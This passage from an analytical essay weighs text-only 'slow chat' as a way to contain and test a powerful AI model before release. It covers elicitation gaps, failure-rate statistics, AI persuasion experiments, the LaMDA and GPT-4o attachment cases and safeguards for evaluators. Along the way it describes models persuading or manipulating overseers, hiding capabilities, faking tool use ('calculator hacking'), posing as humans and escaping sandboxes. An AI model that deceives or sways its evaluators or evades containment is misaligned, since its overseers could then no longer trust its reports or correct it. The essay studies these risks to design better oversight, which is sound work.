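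A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, and a developer has one particular model to study. One example is the search for "busy beavers", very simple idealised computers that do as much as possible before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment to this search to illustrate how hard containment would be. In 2016 mathematicians had not settled the case of machines with five internal states. About forty of these machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the case by proving, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The five-state case was solved even though the general problem remains unsolvable. However, a language model is vastly more complicated than any of these machines,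 and nobody knows how to produce a comparable proof for one.

A time limit changes the problem too, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models, which do a fixed amount of computation per token and are cut off after a set number of tokens. If the input also has a maximum length, a checker could in principle try every possible input and judge every output. That guarantee doesn't hold when the model runs in a loop as an agent, unless the whole loop is limited too. The impossibility proof therefore doesn't cover a text chat of fixed length.

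Checking a model's output for every possible question would be impractical, even if questions were short. A 300-character question, stored at eight bits per character, can take 2 to the power of 2,400 forms, a number with more than 700 digits. The checker would also need a rule for deciding which outputs are harmful, and in a chat study that depends on what readers do after seeing them. Melo and colleagues proposed building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished model, but this would not help a developer who has already trained a language model.

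Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that phones have not started a nuclear war. They doubted that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt may be reasonable, but it rests on what such a system might be able to do rather than on their proof. The proof would apply equally to a checker for word processors, so it can't show that slow chat is more dangerous than other ways of studying a model.

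### How capable a model would have to be

Defenders of slow chat can accept much of this argument but reply that it applies only to models above some level of capability. The argument's proponents mostly agree, and they set that level high. Yudkowsky's claim is about a "transhuman" mind that thinks faster and better than a person. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but he saw better prospects for containing systems at or slightly above the human level. Yampolskiy deliberately analysed the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. None of them gave developers a test for whether a new model had reached the relevant level.

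The GPT-5 released in 2025 was far below all of these levels, so the argument matters only for the older meaning of "GPT-5-class".

The AI-box games suggest that a model could become dangerous at a lower level of ability than the proponents' own descriptions imply, because the players who won were human. A model facing a lone gatekeeper with the power to release it might need only a well-prepared human's skill at persuasion and the patience to use it. It could have that skill and still be worse than people at many other things, such as running a long project, so overall intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Controlled studies of AI persuasion test the relevant ability more directly.

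## The case that a chat-only study would teach too little

Even if the evaluators resist any model's attempts to persuade them, some critics would object to the study because the developer plans to release the model into conditions that a slow chat leaves out. Customers will give it tools, let it work for hours and send it far more questions in a day than a team of evaluators could type in years.

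These critics disagree about what to do instead. Some want pre-release agentic tests, in which the model acts over many steps with tools such as a computer or a browser. Others doubt that any test can stand in for real use, and prefer to release models in stages and learn from what happens.

### What a conversation leaves out

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators manage to draw out and what somebody else could get from the same model later. OpenAI acknowledged such a gap in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It called its results a lower bound, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding might bring out more. (Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it.)

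Fixing a faulty computer program shows how wide the gap can be between what a model does in slow chat and what it could do with a computer. In chat, the evaluator pastes in the code, and the model has to find the fault by reading. If it needs to write a 2,000-word replacement, the typing takes 57 minutes, and nobody is allowed to run the result. With a computer, the same model could run the program, read the error message, change a line and try again thirty times in that hour. The chat measures whether the model can write a correct program without testing it, which few programmers would attempt.

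Parallel attempts widen the gap further. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, an evaluator who asks five times has a 77% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who runs a hundred copies has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one success, and if a program can check the answers, the failed attempts cost only money. Further training can also make a model much better at a narrow task, and a customer or the developer may do that training months after the chat study ends.

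### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed a measure that captures some of what chat misses. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives a model the same tasks, with tools, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time people need rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

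GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes describes how hard a task it could manage, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the figure compares GPT-5 with a freelancer on the first day, not an employee who knows the project.

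To get such a figure, METR first tries different scaffolding on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each of the main tasks, around a thousand runs in all, and checks the successes for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR could not do any of this under the rules of slow chat.

METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a danger through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. The time horizon was only part of the evidence. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident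 that the measurements were not misleading.

A slow-chat study could copy the checklist, which requires nothing from the model, and people could read samples of the model's reasoning. But the study would have no substitute for the long tasks. Evaluators can't conclude that a model is too weak to do something unless they have given it a fair chance to do it.

The limits of a chat-only study mattered more by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were rapidly getting better at AI research and development, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*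 (2026), METR then added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

The same models did worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument requires no tools, so a slow chat could reveal that weakness but miss how well the models do long software tasks. Its evaluators might then underestimate the model.

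Extrapolating from short questions to long tasks is also hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most questions that fit into a slow chat are probably short tasks, and good answers to them reveal little about how a system would do on a five-hour job.

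Agentic tests also have trouble keeping up with models. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests had too few very long tasks (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimated that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

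### Learning from release

OpenAI calls its preferred approach iterative deployment. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only rehearse for the moment, treating weak systems with more caution than their power warranted. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks developers make each one safe by learning from the one before. Releasing each one also gives society time to adapt.

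The argument depends on each model being only slightly stronger than the last, so that its failures will probably resemble those developers have already seen, on a scale they can deal with. This describes the GPT-5 of 2025 well, but the older meaning of "GPT-5-class" implied a large jump of unknown size, and iterative deployment is based on the assumption that such jumps won't happen. Someone who proposes slow chat for such a model and someone at OpenAI who thinks it a waste of time may agree about testing and disagree only about how suddenly AI improves.

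OpenAI's experience with one model gives both camps of critics some support. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, but it found the failures before any public release. It also concluded that a useful test should match the type and length of work in real use, which is what the agentic camp has been asking for.

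Even a good agentic test may differ a lot from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tests on tidy software tasks can therefore overstate how well a model handles messy ones, even though chat is likely to understate what it can do. Supporters of staged release can reasonably reply that only real use shows how a model performs in practice, but if a failure does irreversible harm, this approach would reveal it only after the harm was done.

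### The arithmetic of rare failures

Scale is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the public only ever used the model for chat. Suppose the model does something seriously wrong in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. At that rate, *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

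A very large chat study might have 200 testers who each hold 20 conversations a day for 60 days, for a total of 240,000. If none goes wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/240,000, or 1 in 80,000. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 12,500 times in a billion conversations. Five evaluators working at the same pace for 20 days would hold 2,000 conversations, and if none went wrong, the upper bound would still allow 1.5 million failures in a billion.

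These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But testing for longer would not lower the limits much in practice. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion conversations, the 200 testers would need three billion conversations without a failure, which would take them about two thousand years.

The formula also rests on assumptions that a real study would not fully meet:

- The conversations are independent. Ten versions of one question count for less than ten different questions.
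- They resemble what the public will ask, including what people will ask once they discover what the new model can do.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The model behaves as it would after release, whether or not it can tell that it is in a test.

Missed failures alone can change the result considerably. When OpenAI researchers planned an audit of about 700,000 conversations, they assumed only that it would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, whereas the simple formula would have given 1 in 233,000.

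Even a study as small as a month of chat is a good way to find common failures, the kind many customers would notice in the first week after release. The five evaluators have an 86% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and would almost certainly see one that occurs once in 100.

### Getting more from a small sample

Asking a question many times yields more information than asking it once, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's risk by its elicitation probability, the share of replies that show an unwanted behaviour. The paper's method, developed at Anthropic, uses the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

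Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour in one reply out of 1,000, or 10⁻³, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it in one out of 100, or 10⁻². Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The exponent for the riskiest of 10,000 queries would then be 1.33, so that query would produce the behaviour about once in 22 replies. For the riskiest of 100,000, the exponent would be 0.89, or about once in 8 replies. In practice, the researchers fitted this trend to the ten riskiest queries in each test.

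They tried the method on computer-generated requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. Forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

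Estimating the probability for each of 900 queries by asking it 100 times would take 90,000 replies, which would occupy the 200 testers for more than three weeks. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. The calculation requires access to the computer running the model but no reply from it. Because it returns only a number, a cautious developer might do it before letting the model write anything.

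The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries and assumed that later queries would be the same kind as earlier ones. That assumption fails when attackers change tactics after each refusal or when customers find new uses for a better model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took their test questions from real conversations. OpenAI's trial check of GPT-5.4 had used the same approach. The researchers cut off each old conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about a tool's results. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates in actual use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four GPT-5 models.

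When the rate of a type of banned content changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from conversations chosen for their difficulty, were right in 7. But for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

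Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blamed most of their largest errors on differences between the test setup and the real product. A slow chat differs from the product much more and could not have revealed calculator hacking, because the model would have had no browser.

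At the measured rates, evaluators would also learn little from a few hundred borrowed conversations in a slow chat. Fabricated facts, the most common of the 20 problems, appeared in about 3 of every 1,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and harassment in about 6 of every 10,000. With 300 conversations, evaluators could expect to see about one fabrication and probably no harassment. Williams and colleagues noted that even a simulation of one million conversations would be unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is a little under 10%.

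### Chat as a first stage

Defenders of slow chat can accept nearly all of this and still want to begin with chat. They see it as the first of several stages, used only to decide whether it is safe to go on to the next. If the model tries to manipulate an evaluator in the first week, the developer finds out before giving it access to a computer. The developer could move from chat to a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the model can act without reaching outside systems, then to limited use by staff, and then to release to a small share of customers.

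Agentic tests carry their own risks, so the order of testing matters. Williams and colleagues pointed out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast, such as leaked data. They explored a stage between chat and live testing, in which a second model simulates the computer by making up plausible results for the first model's commands. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model had to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and at first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. The full version goes beyond text-only chat because it runs some commands on the copied code, but the new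 model never touches a live system.

Chat is also the right way to test for harms that happen in chat. Some problems emerge only after many exchanges, so OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, with a simulated user that responded to what the model wrote. It also ran HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 asked for missing information less often than GPT-5.2 did, which a doctor could notice within an afternoon of slow chat.

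The speed limit is a problem even here. GPT-5.4's HealthBench answers averaged 3,311 characters, or roughly 550 words, so each would take about 16 minutes at 35 words a minute. Evaluators would probably ask for shorter answers, and the advice they studied would then differ from what patients will get. The same system card includes tests that have no chat equivalent, such as whether the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email it opens, or deletes a user's work while tidying up files.

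The weak point in the plan is the move from chat to the sandbox. Whether the sandbox will hold a model depends heavily on the model's skill with tools, which chat measures poorly. Evaluators can learn a little more by describing the planned sandbox and asking the model how someone might break out of it. If it names a flaw that the security engineers missed, they can fix the flaw and prepare for a model that is good at finding others. If it names none, they can't tell whether it couldn't find one, could have found one with a computer to experiment on, or found one and chose not to mention it.

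## Whether the model could talk its evaluators round

A staged study works only if the developer can trust what the evaluators report. The model could make those reports unreliable by hiding what it can do or by changing the evaluators' minds. The few AI-box games suggest that a determined person can sometimes win someone over in a text chat. Researchers have since run much larger experiments to measure how persuasive AI systems are, and one team tested them at almost exactly the speed slow chat would allow.

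### The contest with human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that compared AI models with human persuaders. The researchers, most of them at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, registered their plans in advance and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

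In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. Conversations lasted two to ten rounds, with a median time of 14 minutes. Some ratings would have shifted anyway, so the researchers compared each group with people who had chatted to ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

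The human persuaders had several advantages. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent an average of eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 87 persuaders were selected from 1,154 online workers through a four-round tournament. A later experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to persuade by giving information.

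On average, the AI models moved people about 13 points towards the proposal. The table compares this with each human group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

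Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none matched the AI average.

### What the speed limit changed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to reduce these differences by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

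The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points, the best human result, although their improvement could have been due to chance. The full-speed AI still moved people 4.1 points more than they did.

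The researchers also slowed some of the AI models down, aiming for 51 words a message and 92 seconds a reply. The messages averaged 55 words, or about 36 words a minute, so these participants were in effect having a slow chat. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The speed limit removed about 30% of the AI's persuasive effect, which is fair evidence in favor of slow chat. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as elite debaters who had coaching and about 16 hours of paid preparation. If the new model were at least as persuasive as models the public could already use, an evaluator in a slow chat would face a persuader at least as good as those debaters.

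Hackenburg and colleagues think the speed limit worked by reducing the number of factual claims the AI made. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Participants' ratings fit this explanation too. When the AI was slowed, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Ratings of how understood participants felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

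If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a slow chat may protect evaluators much less the longer it runs. The slowed AI made its 12 claims in roughly 350 words. At the same density, a model writing a thousand words an hour would make about 34 claims in that time, nearly as many as the fast AI made in a whole conversation. Nobody knows whether claims spread over an hour persuade as well as claims packed into 14 minutes. The speed limit changed both the length of the messages and the delay between them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The delays were also random, so the experiment is a poor test of a model that uses the time to plan.

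An earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute, with more than 42,000 people and 19 models, gives some reassurance about that planning. Tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics added little to their persuasiveness, as Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. A model that used its hidden working to predict one evaluator's reactions might therefore gain less than the AI-box players would expect. But the models in that study had only a few facts about each person, and a model in a month-long study would have pages of the evaluator's own writing unless the developer wiped its memory between sessions.

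Participants in Hackenburg's experiments were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Evaluators could protect themselves better by checking the model's claims. If each claim takes ten minutes to check, an hour of slow chat would take nearly six hours to check, which two colleagues could finish in an afternoon. An hour of chat at full speed could take them several days. But checking wouldn't protect the evaluators from a one-sided selection of true claims, and a very capable model might make some claims that nobody could check.

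### How evaluators differ from the people in the experiments

Most of the participants had no particular reason to resist persuasion. They were online survey workers talking to a stranger about subjects such as public policy, and many had probably not thought hard about the proposal before. Evaluators would know they were talking to an AI, would expect it to try to persuade them, and would probably know more about the subject. But in the experiments, the AI's lead over people was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Merely knowing that they're talking to an AI may not help evaluators at all, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

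A ten-point shift on a hundred-point scale also matters much less for some decisions than for others. An evaluator who rates a model's readiness for release at 20 out of 100 won't approve it at 30. An evaluator who was already close to approving it might do so after the same shift, and several evaluators could be that close after a month of good behaviour from the model.

However, evaluators would talk to the model for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the persuasive effect, which they listed as a question for future research. They also noted that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective. Their persuaders were strangers to the participants, but evaluators would be familiar with the model after a month.

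Some writers doubt that the experimental results mean much outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, called the set-ups "quite contrived" and judged that, at persuasion in the broad sense, AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that if every political campaign and intelligence agency could buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. Simon's explanation is that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

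That explanation is plausible for elections, but it doesn't fit evaluators well, because they are paid to give the model their full attention, read every word and keep coming back. A slow-chat study is much more like the experiments than like a political campaign, so we can infer little about how evaluators would cope from the absence of AI persuasion in public life. Simon also points out that settled views are hard to shift, which would protect evaluators if they started with a settled view of what would count as a dangerous model.

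Linch also described an experiment outside the laboratory, in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o argue on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts appeared to be more persuasive than about 98% of the human users, whereas OpenAI's test of the model's written arguments had put it at about the 78th percentile. In some posts the model pretended to be a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. A model can't easily pose as a human to evaluators who know what it is, but it could still invent an experience, a fear or a reason for needing help.

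### Whether a model would try

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade. The danger in a pre-release study also depends on whether the model would try to persuade its evaluators without being told to.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested part of this at FAR.AI in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They asked models to talk someone into a view and counted how often the models tried, whether or not the arguments would work. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on plainly harmful subjects, such as terrorism, but they turned down only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control. Models from six months earlier had turned down almost none of these requests.

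Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including those on plainly harmful subjects, where its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied 35% of the time. Compliance rose and fell sharply from one Gemini release to the next, so a developer can't assume that a new model will be as reluctant as the last one. Evaluators could test its reluctance in a slow chat. At 92 seconds a reply, a hundred such requests would take about two and a half hours, plus typing time.

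A high rate of compliance with open requests to persuade people of something harmful would be a useful warning. A low rate would show that the model refuses such requests, as most developers train their models to do. It would be much weaker evidence about whether the model was misaligned but careful enough to wait for a better opportunity.

### Belief, attachment and action

An evaluator can believe something false about the model without acting on it, grow fond of the model and still judge it correctly, or act on a request without believing much of what came with it. The developer has to worry about all three, because a mistaken belief can distort a report, fondness can make an evaluator reluctant to recommend retraining or deleting the model, and a single action can break the containment.

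Persuading people to believe something and getting them to act can be different skills. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action. So in their fourth experiment they measured action directly. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 of the professional canvassers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. Donating part of a pound is a much smaller step than breaking an employer's security rules, and the AI in this experiment had no speed limit, but the result shows that it can influence what people do as well as how they answer questionnaires.

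Blake Lemoine's case involved much higher stakes. Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing LaMDA, an experimental chat model, for discriminatory language in autumn 2021. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reported that Lemoine noticed LaMDA writing about its rights and personhood when they discussed religion, and pressed further. His job was similar to the evaluator's in the slow-chat proposal, and he also communicated with the model through text.

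Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was a person. According to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), he said the chats had persuaded him that it deserved to be treated as a sentient being. He told Tiku that he had reached this conclusion as a priest and then tried to prove it by experiment. He also became attached to LaMDA. In his last message to a 200-person Google mailing list, he asked colleagues to take care of it while he was away, and he later wrote on his blog that he missed it.

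Lemoine also sent executives a document arguing that LaMDA might be sentient, and he published transcripts after Google reviewed and rejected the claim. He spoke to a representative of a congressional committee and invited a lawyer to his home. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he insists that LaMDA asked him for a lawyer and, after talking to the one he brought, chose to hire that lawyer. Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules.

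No one has shown that LaMDA was pursuing an aim, and it was far weaker than the models of 2026. The case is therefore evidence of how easily some people can be swayed, but we can learn little from it about how far a capable manipulator could go. LaMDA's influence was also limited. Lemoine shared the transcripts outside the company but did not release the model itself. Google told NPR that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022).

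Attachment alone can also change what a developer does. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from most people's ChatGPT accounts. Some users protested at once, and within three days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him saying that people's attachment to particular AI models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

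Not all of the protesters were attached to GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts in the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal bond with the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. In many others, users complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and posts with stronger complaints of this kind were more likely to discuss users' rights. OpenAI (2026) later said some paying customers had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

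People defended GPT-4o even though it didn't organise the campaign. Some of what they liked may have been close to what OpenAI wanted to fix. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that users' opposition to retiring such a model is itself a safety problem. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that users' attachment can keep systems in service longer than is technically sensible, and that regulators have to act before it spreads.

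A pre-release study has an advantage here, because the public can't campaign to keep a model it has never used. Only the evaluators could become attached to it, and they would use it for weeks, whereas GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. But an evaluator might find no manipulation and still like the model too much to recommend deleting it.

### Safeguards for the evaluators

The simplest precaution is to make sure that no evaluator can give the model more access. Even if the model persuaded an evaluator to give it a browser, the evaluator would be unable to do so. This would block the direct route that the AI-box players used, but a persuaded evaluator could still help the model in other ways. Lemoine had no authority to release LaMDA, but he published his conversations with it and invited a lawyer to represent it.

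Evaluators without that power still influence the people who have it, because the developer relies on their reports. To limit this influence, the developer could fix the pass marks before the first session and show the gatekeepers only the scores. An evaluator who had grown fond of the model would then find it harder to explain away a bad result. But the gatekeepers would lose much of the value of the conversations, because the oddest and most informative exchanges may not fit any score chosen in advance.

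Requiring several people to approve a request works well if they judge independently. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of winning over any one reader, which is within the range for human persuaders converting opponents in Hackenburg's experiments. If three independent readers must all approve, the model's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. At 48%, the rate for the full-speed AI, the chance would be 11%. These numbers are only illustrations, because approving a dangerous request is a different decision from supporting a policy.

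But readers of the same transcript see the same arguments, and an argument that persuades one reader will probably persuade others. Suppose the model finds an argument that persuades 90% of readers a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time its argument persuades only 10%. Each reader's chance of being persuaded is still 30%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The chance that all three are persuaded is now 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³, or about 18%.

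| Readers who must all approve | Chance if they judge independently | Chance if they share the same exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% |

Adding two more readers barely helps if all three see the same arguments. It would be better to give them different evidence, for example by having one read the whole transcript, another see only the request and a list of checked facts, and a third question the model in a fresh chat. Each should write down a verdict before hearing the others', because a reader who has been persuaded can pass the argument on.

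The LaMDA case suggests that such separation can work. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, though she had warned about this illusion and was unlikely to be fooled by it. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said it didn't. Lemoine replied that LaMDA was telling Tiku what she wanted to hear. A second evaluator who got that answer in a fresh chat would have had good reason to suspect that LaMDA had also been telling Lemoine what he wanted to hear.

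Even with independent readers, the risk of a wrongful approval grows each time the model asks for more access. If a panel of three readers wrongly approves 2.7% of requests, and the model makes twenty requests, each to a fresh panel, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.973²⁰, or 42%. The developer could prevent this by refusing all such requests during the study, and could record them as findings.

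Rotating the evaluators limits how long the model has to persuade each one and how fond of it they can become. A newcomer may also notice that a colleague has started to defend the model. But rotation exposes more people to the model, which is a drawback if one convinced person can do harm alone. Lemoine was one case among Google's "hundreds" of staff. If the rate is about 1 in 300, a team of five has a 1.7% chance of including someone who would react as he did, and a rotation of fifty has a 15% chance. Shorter contact should lower the risk for each person, but no one has measured by how much. Rotation therefore makes most sense when no evaluator acting alone can copy transcripts out of the building or grant access.

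A delay before the decision would let some of the model's influence wear off, though perhaps not quickly enough. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The researchers didn't measure what remained after a week or a month. Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A developer with a finished product is unlikely to wait half a year for its evaluators' opinions to settle. A week's pause would mainly give people who had never spoken to the model time to check its claims.

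## What information can pass through a text channel

An evaluator whom the model never persuades of anything can still carry something dangerous out of the room, because they remember what they have read. Leakage means that information reaches someone or something the developer did not intend it to reach. It can happen in a slow-chat study in four ways:

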